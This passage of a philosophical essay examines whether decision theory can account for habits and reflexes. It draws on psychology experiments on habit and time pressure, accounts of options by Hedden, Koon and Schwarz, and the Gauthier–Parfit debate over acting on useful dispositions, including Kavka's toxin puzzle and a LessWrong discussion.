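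Perhaps the best evidence that people have strict habits is a field experiment, described by de Wit and colleagues, in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference to how much they ate. They presumably disliked stale popcorn equally in both places, so the cinema seems to have triggered the eating.

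These results give mixed support to the claim that most behaviour is not chosen. Strict habits exist, but people given a clear change in payoffs and time to think about it usually adjust, even after thousands of repetitions. A critic can fairly object that the experiments made adjusting unusually easy, because participants had just been told, or could plainly see, that something had changed, and most had nothing else to attend to.

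### Taking away the time

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tried to observe people's responses before they had time to correct them. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, one group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while another stopped once they had learned the keys, after about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures, and everyone learned the new arrangement.

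In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare by varying how soon before the fourth tone the picture appeared. The heavily trained group often pressed the old key when they had little time, but when they had more than about 600 milliseconds they did no worse than the people who had barely practised.

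These people knew the new arrangement and used it correctly when they had time. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the old response remains even when it doesn't show, and that a slower process normally replaces it before the person moves. This might also explain why longer practice made so little difference in de Wit's experiments.

A motorcyclist who is used to modern bikes and buys an old British one is in much the same position. The rear brake is under her left foot and the gear lever is under her right, the reverse of the modern layout. She knows this and rides without trouble until a dog runs out, when she tries to brake with her right foot and stamps on the gear lever.

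Several laboratories have replicated Hardwick's main result, but it may not apply to every kind of habit. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same training, with 1,440 trials over six days. Participants learned whether to telephone or cycle to each of four organisations to give a character called Sam a view of nature or a chance to meet people. One group of 28 then had to swap responses for two of the organisations. The other group, of 29, learned that Sam was bored of one reward, so they should stop responding to the organisations that provided it. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

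The swap group behaved like Hardwick's participants. With less than half a second to prepare, they got 89% of the unchanged responses right but 64% of the swapped ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, the share of swapped trials on which they made the old response was about 28 percentage points lower.

The other group, by contrast, held back on about 83% of the trials where they should have, even with less than half a second to respond. With more time, their mistaken responses became slightly more common. Part of the explanation is that people in a hurry often didn't press anything, including on about a fifth of the trials where they should have. Once Rafei and colleagues allowed for this, more time did help a little, but much less than in the swap group.

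Some of these mistakes may also have come from forgetting rather than habit. On the first day, participants correctly answered 93% of questions about which organisation led to which reward, but before the test they answered only 79% correctly. People who remembered less tended to make more mistakes. The groups were small, so the details could change, but the comparison suggests that people in a hurry can hold back an old response more easily than they can replace it with a new one.

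The driver in the residential street has about a second, which may not be enough, because her task is harder than the one Hardwick's participants had. They knew that one of four pictures was about to appear, and they only had to move a finger. She has to notice something she isn't expecting, recognise it as a bicycle and move her foot. If the right response is her usual one, as it is here, the lack of time does no harm. If she needed to do something else, the experiments suggest that she might still brake, even if she knew exactly what to do.

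### Reflexes with instructions

A habit takes practice, but some fast responses can change from one moment to the next. When something suddenly pulls a person's arm, the stretched muscles respond in stages. The first response is so quick that only the spinal cord can produce it. The second, the *long-latency stretch response*, follows at about 50 milliseconds, before any deliberate movement. Weinman, Arfa-Fatollahkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction*, describe it as the fastest response that directly involves the brain's cortex.

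Even a response that happens in 50 milliseconds can vary with what a person has agreed to do. In a classic kind of experiment, a person holds a handle and agrees either to resist a sudden pull or to let go. Her long-latency response is stronger if she has agreed to resist, although she has no time to think about the agreement once the pull begins.

*Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* reviews this work, including experiments by Andrew Pruszynski, Stephen Scott and their colleagues. The long-latency response varies with the person's intention and the goal of the task, and it can also be involved while the person is still deciding. It also seems to depend on what the person sees. In *Modulations of stretch reflex by altering visuomotor contexts*, researchers jerked people's wrists while the people watched visual feedback on their movements. Rotating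 the visual feedback made the response smaller, but having people tilt their heads didn't.

The earliest spinal response may be adjustable too. In an experiment in *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, a person holds the handle of a robot arm and sees which of two targets she must reach for. After a short or longer delay, the robot pushes her hand towards that target or away from it. *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* (Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou, 2025) reports that recent studies suggest people adjust both the spinal and the long-latency responses to suit the coming movement, provided they have more than 250 milliseconds to prepare.

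The person holding the handle can't decide anything in the 50 milliseconds after the pull, but a second earlier she could choose whether to resist or let go, and that choice changes how her muscles respond. A decision theorist can therefore treat the choice as a policy for what to do if the handle moves.

We can draw only limited conclusions about the driver's case from these experiments. Braking for a bicycle depends on seeing and recognising it, which takes far longer than detecting a stretched muscle. The experiments also strengthen or weaken a response that everyone already has, so they don't show that anybody can create a new one just by agreeing to it.

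### Deciding in advance

Psychologists have a method for that, or at least for something close to it. An *implementation intention* is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", such as "if I see a ball roll into the road, I will brake". It names a cue and the response to it, unlike a goal such as "I will drive carefully". Wood and colleagues used the idea when they asked their participants to describe how they would remember to fill in the diary each hour.

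Rationalists call such plans *trigger-action plans*, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit with close ties to LessWrong, has taught them at its workshops. A trigger-action plan is a rough rule for everyday life that someone deliberately chooses, so the essayist who accused rationalists of neglecting such rules overlooked at least this one.

The plans often help people achieve their goals, as Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis and a much larger one by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024 both found. But people can achieve a goal without acquiring anything like a reflex. A man who plans to go running when his alarm rings may remember the plan and decide to keep to it. The plan is still useful to him, but a driver with less than a second to act wouldn't have time to remember a plan and decide to follow it.

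The evidence on breaking old habits is weaker. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a study by Webb and colleagues in which people practised a task for five days until they could spot a target automatically. An if-then plan disrupted this new habit, but the same kind of plan did not stop people smoking. In another experiment, Verhoeven and colleagues used a game in which some rewards had lost their value. People who planned their response to a particular picture made fewer mistakes than people who resolved not to press for a particular reward. De Wit and colleagues found that a planning technique had no effect in their coin experiment.

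An if-then plan may work by attaching a response to a cue, which would explain the difference between Verhoeven's two groups. Someone with such a plan only has to recognise the picture, whereas someone who resolves not to press for a reward has to see the picture, remember which reward it leads to, and remember that she no longer wants it.

So the choice of cue also matters a lot. A driver who has planned to brake for balls may get no help from her plan when a bicycle rolls out instead. If she broadens the cue to "anything unexpected", she may struggle to recognise it in time, and she may also brake for plastic bags when there is a lorry behind her.

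## Whether a reflex can count as an option

An if-then plan may prepare the driver for a bicycle, but once the bicycle appears she may have no say in what her foot does. That suggests an argument for leaving reflexes out of decision theory altogether:

1. Decision theory ranks only an agent's options.
2. An option must be under the agent's control when she decides.
3. A reflex is not under her control at that time.
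4. Therefore decision theory does not rank reflexes.

It is hard to dispute that decision theory ranks only options, although one can calculate an expected utility for anything that might be true. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is enormous, but nobody ought to bring it about, because nobody can. An accident investigator could likewise work out how good it was that a driver's foot reached the brake, without implying that the driver ought to have put it there.

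Decision theory may not need to rank reflexes in order to guide or criticise people. Hedden uses "ought" to guide people, to criticise them, and to predict what rational people will do. No theory could guide a patient whose leg kicks when the doctor taps her knee, and nobody would criticise her for kicking. When people do criticise someone for a response she couldn't help, they usually have an earlier choice in mind. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, imagines a driver, Lisa, who hits a pedestrian because she drank too much at dinner to be able to swerve in time. It may be fair to blame her for the accident, but only because she chose to drink and drive.

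To forecast what drivers will do, an insurer has to account for at least some of what they do without deciding. Decision theory leaves such behaviour out, but this is a defect only if one expects the theory to predict or explain all behaviour.

### What counts as an option

A strict enough definition of "decision" would exclude nearly all fast behaviour. In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, the computer scientist Bergstra (2012) requires a decision to involve explicit intentions, an expectation of how it will serve them, and a tangible piece of information as its result, such as a signed contract. By this definition, which he admits is exotic, a driver who stops when a traffic light turns red takes no decision. But he allows that she can still respond rationally, given some theory of what she is trying to optimise.

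Hedden uses "decision" more loosely and argues that decisions are the only options anyone has. In his main example, Jane comes to a raging creek on a hike. She can in fact ford it, and doing so would be best, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she can get across. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back.

If fording the creek is one of her options, though, the formula ranks it highest, because it counts only the case in which she gets across. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 4, and trying and failing is worth −50, and she gives herself a 70% chance of getting across.

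Ford the creek: 10

Turn back: 4

Decide to ford the creek: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8

The numbers are invented, but they show why Hedden prefers to rank decisions. Only the last line includes the chance that she fails.

If he is right, nothing the driver does with her body is an option, whether it is braking or walking to the car. These actions are possible results of her options. The patient at the doctor's can decide to hold her leg still, and that decision is still an option, though it has little value because her leg will kick anyway.

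Hedden also requires that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Koon argues that this would leave everybody with no options at all. A woman who is about to decide where to have lunch could be in exactly the same state of mind as another woman whom a bus is about to kill. The second woman has no options, because even a decision takes a little time and she has no time left. If the first woman must have the same options as the second, she has none either. This is a strong objection, and Koon concludes that a person's options depend partly on the world outside her head.

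Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of small movements, one for each muscle or mental faculty under the agent's conscious control. The agent gets a new set of options only when she becomes able to change some part of what she is doing. So when the bicycle appears, the driver is still carrying out the option she took a moment earlier, with her foot on the accelerator. If her foot reaches the brake before she can consciously change anything, braking was not one of her options.

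A driver who has no time to swerve may still have other options. Koon describes someone who could invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump. He buys the lottery tickets, and we can still criticise him for not investing. In the same way, the driver may have time to adjust how hard she brakes, and she ought to do that as well as she can.

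Consciousness matters much less in Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020). He compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. If you fall, you will hit the ground whatever you want or believe, but at the junction your beliefs and desires affect whether you turn left or right. For Schwarz, you can do something if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if you would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires. By "decision" he means whatever inner state turns beliefs and desires into behaviour, whether or not you are aware of it.

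Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman aims at a distant target and shifts his rifle slightly when the wind picks up. The marksman could hold his joints in thousands of ways, and he couldn't describe the one he has picked. The adjustment is still voluntary, according to Schwarz, because the marksman's goals and information explain it. This is a problem for Hedden, since "he decides to shoot at the target" fits all of these ways equally well.

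Schwarz's solution is to treat human options like a robot's motor commands. A robot may learn that a command moves it left 80% of the time but works less well on a slippery floor. It can choose well between commands with no description of any of them in ordinary terms.

Of these accounts, Schwarz's is the most useful for fast behaviour. It sets no minimum time, and one can test it by changing what people want or know and seeing whether they respond differently. He admits he hasn't specified which changes in belief and desire count. A woman who had wanted to be a boxer for ten years might no longer flinch, but that doesn't put her flinching under her control tonight. We should therefore consider only changes in what she wants or believes at the time.

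*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, drops the control requirement and defines an option as a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. Someone choosing a restaurant picks from the few she thinks of, not from every restaurant in town. She can also have an option that isn't feasible, such as eating at a restaurant that closed last week. Reflexes still don't count as options, because a driver who brakes by reflex doesn't picture herself braking before she does it.

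### Guiding a movement without starting it

People can also control movements that they did nothing to start. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this point in 1978 with the example of a driver coasting downhill. If the driver is happy with the car's speed and direction, he may never touch the pedals. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong.

People can interrupt many of their habits. A woman who locks her front door without thinking would stop if she heard her son shout from upstairs. She therefore has the option to let the habit run or interrupt it, even on mornings when she has no reason to interrupt it. This means decision theory can rank a lot of behaviour that nobody consciously starts.

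Frankfurt's point doesn't apply to the fastest reflexes, because it requires the agent to notice a problem and act on it before the movement is over. Nobody can do that in the 50 milliseconds before stretched arm muscles respond. The answer is less clear when the agent has a few hundred milliseconds, since people in the time-pressure experiments held back old responses more easily than they replaced them.

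### Five cases

One can classify quick or thoughtless behaviour by asking whether the person would have acted differently if she had wanted or believed something different at that moment, and whether she could have stopped.

A passenger blinks when an insect hits the windscreen, even though she knows the glass will stop it and she would rather keep her eyes open. Her beliefs and desires make no difference, and the blink is over before she can stop it, so neither blinking nor not blinking is an option for her.

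A knife takes about 0.43 seconds to fall from a 90-centimetre worktop to the floor. A cook who grabs at it knows it is a knife and does not want to catch the blade. She grabs because something is falling, and would have done the same for a spoon. So for most cooks, grabbing does not count as an option. But some start to reach and then pull back, and for them letting the hand carry on is a bad option.

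A tennis serve at 200 kilometres an hour would cover the 23.8 metres between the baselines in about 0.43 seconds if it didn't slow down, so the receiver has only a little longer than the cook. Yet she still hits the ball towards her opponent's weaker side, or over the opponent's head if the opponent has run to the net. Her return is an option because, like the marksman's adjustment, it depends on what she wants and what she sees. Koon might count less of it as an option, since the receiver may have little conscious control once the ball is in the air. Either way, a lack of time doesn't by itself show that a movement wasn't an option.

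A woman who sets out for the beach on a Saturday but drives towards the office out of habit has twenty minutes to correct herself. If she had realised where she was heading, she would have turned round. Turning round was therefore an option, and a better one than carrying on, so she made a mistake by her own standards. *Options as mentalia* implies that she had no such option, because it never occurred to her. That excuses her too easily, since she knew the way to the beach and only had to pay attention.

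"Freezing" in an emergency can mean two different things. Someone may want to run but find that her legs won't move, in which case running isn't an option for her. Or, like the philosophy professor at the trolley controls, someone may be able to move but unable to decide what to do. Staying still is an option for him, and he takes it for as long as he deliberates, which has its own bad consequences. A bystander could tell the difference by shouting "Turn!" If he turns, he had control all along and just hadn't decided what to do.

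The driver's braking may or may not count as an option. If she would have braked more gently had she known there was a lorry close behind her, she had options, and the investigator can list them as rows in his table. If she would have stamped on the pedal regardless, he has no options to list.

### Utilities as summaries of behaviour

Many economists avoid these questions by using utilities only to summarise what people do. On this *as-if* reading, a woman prefers coffee to tea if she chooses coffee over tea, or would given the choice. If her choices are consistent enough, one can find utilities and probabilities that make her look like an expected utility maximiser. These numbers describe a pattern in her behaviour and needn't correspond to anything in her mind.

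Most philosophers who write about decision theory reject the behavioural reading of preferences, because they want preferences to be mental states that explain choices. Thoma (2021) defends it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning. The next morning she has an important meeting, so she drinks tea to avoid being nervous. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her strict preferences are inconsistent. To make them consistent, a modeller has to use outcomes like "coffee on a morning when there is no important meeting, I'm not late and there is enough left for my flatmate".

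Someone half asleep in her kitchen is unlikely to have attitudes to options described in detail. She just wants a coffee, though she would have thought twice if she had a meeting that day. Thoma argues that she can still be choosing intentionally and doing what best serves her desires. If preferences have to be mental states, the theory must leave out her choice, whereas the as-if reading includes it.

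Decision theory covers much more behaviour if an agent only has to respond consistently to what it registers about its surroundings. It could then apply to many habits and perhaps to a driver's reflexive braking. Thoma points out that researchers have fruitfully applied it to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a lot from ours.

Thoma's examples are unreflective choices, not reflexes, and extending the reading to reflexes makes it much less informative. One would have to say that the passenger prefers to blink at insects behind glass, and that the rat still pressing the lever for spoiled pellets prefers pressing to not pressing. Those utilities fit the behaviour but don't show that something has gone wrong.

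The as-if reading is also a poor source of advice. Suppose the driver is deciding whether to spend $300 on the braking course. If her preferences are just her choices, she will turn out to have preferred whatever she does, so a decision theorist can only check whether this choice fits her others. If she recently paid $400 for tyres that reduced her risk by the same amount, he might ask why she won't pay $300 for the course.

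Buchak (2009) describes a similar argument in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*. If utility merely measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, the theory can require people to be consistent, but it can't restrict what they choose in new situations or explain what causes their choices. Thoma's answer to the complaint about explanation is that the real explanations come from ordinary desires, such as wanting to stay calm for a meeting, and that we can infer those desires from a pattern of choices. But this doesn't help the driver decide about the course.

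Bermúdez goes further and argues that no version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain all at once, and that none can do any of these jobs without the others. Buchak finds the first claim mostly convincing but doubts the second. She argues that we can assess how someone set up a decision problem even if the theory couldn't have helped them set it up. By the same reasoning, an investigator could judge that the driver's response was good without supposing that any theory could have guided it, and without praising her for choosing it.

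### Butterfill's inconsistent set

Psychologists' division between habitual and goal-directed processes creates a different problem. In lecture slides for Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill sets out five claims that are each tempting but can't all be true:

1. Instrumental actions, which people perform to get some result, maximise their expected utility.
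2. Decision theory clarifies what subjective probability and utility are.
3. Subjective probability and utility are the beliefs and desires involved in goal-directed processes.
4. Habitual processes dominate some instrumental actions.
5. Habitual and goal-directed processes can pull in opposite directions.

The rat with the spoiled pellets shows the conflict. It presses the lever from habit, although its desires count against pressing. If pressing maximises expected utility, the utilities can't be the desires in the goal-directed process. The five claims conflict only if habit sometimes overrides that process, as it does here.

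One reply comes from Donald Davidson, who wrote in 1987 that the laws of decision theory define what it is to be rational, rather than describing how all agents behave. A Davidsonian can therefore give up the claim that instrumental actions always maximise expected utility, and the rat is then no longer a counterexample.

Butterfill answers that this concedes the objection. He wanted decision theory to clarify the beliefs and desires that cause people's actions, and a definition of rationality doesn't do that. He is right about that project, but he stresses that he isn't objecting to decision theory itself. Lele and the other critics mostly attack decision theory as a standard for how to live, and people's failure to meet a standard doesn't refute it.

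The Davidsonian still needs an account of options. If the Saturday driver falls short of the definition, she has been irrational, because she could have turned round, but the passenger who blinks at the insect has not been irrational, because she couldn't have done anything else. The definition doesn't distinguish the two cases without something like Schwarz's test.

Butterfill also considers applying expected utility only to goal-directed processes. But habits grow stronger when an action brings a reward, so we would then have to explain what makes something rewarding. If the agent's ordinary preferences determine this, decision theory has explained only part of what preferences are. If a different set of preferences determines it, the two sets may not match.

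The reply he finds most promising distinguishes a process's function from how well the process performs it. Both kinds of process could have the function of maximising expected utility, with habit trading some flexibility for speed. Each would then sometimes make mistakes. A rat that presses for spoiled pellets has made a mistake, but the habit may have served it well over the previous thousand presses.

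## Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

Like the rat, a person can have a disposition that usually serves her well but now works against her. Suppose a woman gets good offers because everyone knows she keeps her word, but today she would gain by breaking it. Some philosophers would argue that she should still keep it:

1. It is rational for her to have the disposition to keep her promises.
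2. That disposition includes keeping promises that it would pay her to break.
3. Therefore it is rational for her to keep a promise that it would pay her to break.

If this kind of argument works, decision theorists can deal with habits and traits by finding the best ones and approving whatever people do because of them. If it doesn't, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

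### Gauthier's defence

David Gauthier defended the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who care only about their own utility still have reason to honour agreements that benefit everyone. A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act that maximises her own expected utility, so she breaks an agreement when she expects to gain by doing so. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating.

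Gauthier defined a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as she would get with any other disposition (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). He then counted an act as rational if it came from a rational disposition.

A person would do even better by looking trustworthy and cheating. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this: others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Whether that is enough to make cheating a bad strategy depends on how often cheats get away with it.

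Suppose two people who make a deal and keep it get 2 each, and two people who make no deal get 1 each. If one of them cheats on a deal, she gets 3 and her victim gets 0. Half the population is trustworthy and the rest are cheats. Two trustworthy people who meet recognise each other and make a deal with probability *p*. A cheat who meets a trustworthy person fools him with probability *q*, and cheats never make deals with each other.

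Trustworthy person: 0.5 × (1 + p) + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 1 + 0.5 × (p − q)

Cheat: 0.5 × (1 + 2q) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + q

Being trustworthy is advantageous only if *p*, the chance that trustworthy people recognise each other, is more than three times *q*, the chance that a cheat fools them. If *p* is 90%, *q* must be below 30%. If only a tenth of the population is trustworthy, *q* must be below about 8%. These payoffs are invented, but Gauthier's condition has the same form. He later gave up the claim that people can't deceive each other, which was a large concession because a cheat who always succeeds does better than anyone.

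The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions might make people's dispositions readable. He argued that emotions commit people to acts against their material interest, and that others can often predict these emotions. In his example, a man owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance covets. Going to court to recover it would cost the man $300 in lost earnings. An acquaintance who thinks the man cares only about money will therefore expect to get away with stealing it, but one who knows the man would go to court out of anger will leave it alone. Guilt can similarly commit people to keeping promises, and blushing helps others recognise who is prone to guilt because it is hard to fake.

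Frank later ran an experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in which strangers talked for half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma. The players predicted better than chance who would cheat. This supports the idea that people can partly read each other, but better-than-chance accuracy could easily fall short of the three-to-one ratio in the example above.

Frank doesn't need Gauthier's argument. He can say that the man benefits from his temper, even though going to court costs the man $100 more than the briefcase is worth.

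### Parfit's coconut

Derek Parfit, the best-known critic of Gauthier's argument, agrees in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to do things that are bad for you. But he denies that this makes it rational to do them.

In his main example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out her threats even when doing so harms her. She has a bomb and hopes to use it to make the other man her slave. His only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. This works because she can see that threatening him is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. If Gauthier is right, the rational thing for him to do is refuse, even though they will both die.

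The disposition can still be worth having. Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 10 units of utility by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by ignoring one.

| | Chance of a threat | Loss if a threat comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known to submit** | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Known to ignore** | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Before any threat, the man is better off being disposed to ignore threats, as long as people with that disposition are threatened less than 0.5% of the time. Once he has been threatened, he loses 10 if he submits and 1,000 if he ignores the threat. These claims are consistent because he chooses his disposition when a threat is unlikely and his reply when it is certain. Gauthier judges the reply by the expected losses of the two dispositions, 5 for submitting and 1 for ignoring, which may be a mistake.

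Gauthier at first accepted that the man should keep the coconut. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The man on the island no longer believes this, so he can hand over the coconut.

Parfit then changed the example so that the disposition had saved the man's life some years ago, which made acquiring it good for him on balance, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still let her blow him up, minutes before his rescue, because the disposition was once useful. It is hard to see why its past usefulness would make that rational.

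Parfit suggests that Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for you. The man could then rationally save himself. But people who could quickly and secretly break a promise would be better off if they stopped being trustworthy for just long enough to do it. Under this rule, they could rationally break it, unless they happened to be negotiating another agreement at the time. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep such promises, so the change defeats the purpose of his theory.

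Another of Parfit's examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, so that the robber can see that threats will not work. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is insane. But if the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Gauthier would still have to call it rational, because it comes from a useful disposition.

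Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory do better than people who accept the standard one. Parfit replies that people should also acquire useful dispositions under the standard theory, and that a belief can be useful without being true. For example, a demon might reward everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument, which used the standard theory to recommend his own. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendations don't matter.

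Gauthier also argued that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. He was discussing nuclear deterrence with the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis. A country deters an attack by being disposed to retaliate, and actually retaliating adds nothing to the deterrence. Parfit treats such acts as unwelcome side effects of a good policy, much as he elsewhere describes some wrong acts that come from good motives as "blameless wrongdoing".

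### Whether one can acquire the disposition

Parfit's man manages to become a threat-ignorer, but acquiring a disposition to do something pointless may be difficult. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

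The money is harder to earn than it looks, because you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. By then you will already have the million or have missed it. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink it. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

According to Kavka, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so you will find it very hard, if not impossible, to form the intention. He compares this to belief, since you can't believe that it is raining just because someone offers to pay you. Mele points out in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that the puzzle is about what intending is as well as which intentions are rational.

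Someone who sincerely accepted Gauthier's argument might have an advantage here. She would think it rational to intend to drink, and therefore rational to drink, so she could form the intention and collect the money. Gauthier made a similar claim about deterrence, arguing that people who thought retaliation irrational couldn't intend it. But as Parfit says, this only moves the problem, because it doesn't explain how anyone could come to believe that retaliation would be rational if it would be pointless and suicidal.

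Kavka's difficulty mostly disappears for reflexes and habits. If the billionaire paid you to be disposed to flinch at a bell, you could spend the evening having a friend ring one and throw a cushion at your head. You wouldn't need a reason to flinch tomorrow. Similarly, a driver can acquire a quick braking response through practice, whether or not she thinks she should brake on a particular occasion.

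### Defining rationality by success

Gauthier's supporters can still ask why rational people should end up worse off. Greene calls theories that start from this thought *success-first* decision theories, and compares testing them to testing a drug. A pharmacist changes the treatment, keeps everything else the same, and sees what happens to the patients. A decision theorist can run a similar test as a thought experiment, but she has to decide what to change.

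In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better if an experimenter changes only the act and leaves the contents of the boxes alone. One-boxing does better if the experimenter changes the decision theory people follow before the predictor examines them. Greene thinks both results are correct and that the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is about which experiment to run.

The same is true of threats. With the probabilities in the table, 1,000 people known to submit to threats receive about 500 threats and lose 5,000 in total, while 1,000 people known to ignore threats receive about one and lose 1,000. But if the experimenter waits until somebody has received a threat and then changes only the reply, submitting loses 990 less than ignoring the threat.

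Greene prefers to test theories, at least on whether to one-box. If two people have the same abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, it would be odd for one to do worse because she is more rational. This is a good reason to want a successful theory, but it doesn't quite answer Parfit. He can accept that people who ignore threats lose less on average and still ask why the one unlucky person among them should die rather than give up a coconut.

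A success-first theorist has to exclude some experiments as unfair. If a demon killed everyone who follows causal decision theory, Greene thinks we would learn as little about the theory as we would learn about a flu drug by poisoning everyone who took it. In a fair experiment, rewards may depend on what people choose or are predicted to choose, but not on which theory they use to choose it. The threat example is fair because the threatener only cares whether her victim would give in.

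Greene finds problems with each of the existing success-first theories. In 1993 Gauthier adopted the view that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. This works for assurances, such as when a driver rescues a man from the desert because he sincerely promises to pay her $100. Paying leaves him much better off than he would have been without the promise. But the view fails for threats. The man with the coconut would be worse off dead than if he had never become an ignorer, so on this view he should submit, and a threatener who can predict what he will do will know this.

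Edward McClennen proposed that people should stick to plans they have resolved to follow. This doesn't help a player who first hears about Newcomb's problem after the prediction has been made. Christopher Meacham's theory avoids this by asking what you would have committed to doing before you had any evidence. But for a causal theorist, the answer depends on how likely it was, before any evidence, that the prediction had already been made, and nobody knows how to work that out. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve this problem.

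Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's account. Fisher argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or causal decision theory over the other. He therefore asks what people use the notion of rationality for, and argues that his theory serves that purpose better. This approach is promising, but people use the notion for several purposes. Someone choosing a business partner may care most about the partner's dispositions, while someone advising a friend with a bomb in front of her only needs to know what the friend should do next.

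Fisher evaluates dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the predictor fills the boxes. Some LessWrong readers objected that the predictor might have made the forecast before the player was born, when she had no dispositions to evaluate. Greene accepts this limit for his own approach, saying that in such a case we would be testing whatever produced the player rather than how she makes decisions.

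Greene also applies his method to people who have little time or ability to calculate. The experimenter sets a time limit and compares how well people do with different decision theories. She wouldn't learn much by comparing acts, because an act has the same results however someone came to choose it.

### The argument on LessWrong

Many LessWrong readers accept something like Gauthier's argument. Yudkowsky advises them to find out which agents end up with the most money, and then to work out from that what is reasonable. The philosopher Richard Chappell disagreed in a LessWrong post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He used Parfit's examples to argue that people can benefit from a disposition without it making their later acts any more reasonable.

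In Chappell's version, Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and Tom, who can see the change, leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him and they both die. Chappell thinks it was sensible to take the pill but foolish to ignore the last threat.

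One reader replied that the site's decision theories are meant for situations where only what you would do matters, not why. That answers another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon tortures people for being too rational, but it doesn't answer Joe's case, because Tom doesn't care why Joe refuses. Another reader thought Joe should have acquired a better disposition, to ignore all threats except those that come from obvious glitches. Parfit had anticipated this reply. Gauthier himself allowed that any exception might make the disposition less valuable, and this one would give Tom a reason to fake a glitch.

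In the longer discussion under *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, another reader valued the pill roughly as the table does. The pill protects Joe from threateners who respond to incentives and exposes him to those who don't, so its value depends on how many of each he expects to meet. The same reader suggested that, after the pill, Joe's last decision was one "in name only".

Several people argued that all acts come from dispositions, so if Joe really was disposed to ignore the threat, it makes no sense to say that he should have done something else. But this argument would excuse everybody. One participant pointed out that someone with a strong aversion to losses could turn down an excellent bet, and nobody could call it a mistake, because he was disposed to turn it down.

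Chappell answered that people usually mean something looser by a disposition. A man can be disposed to ignore threats and still occasionally give in to one, and it is better if he does so when the bomb is real. Chappell also granted that someone building a creature might only want to know which decision procedure gets the best results, but he was interested in which acts are rational, whether or not anyone can reliably perform them. Many of his readers were interested in designing artificial agents, which explains a lot of the disagreement.

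### When no later choice exists

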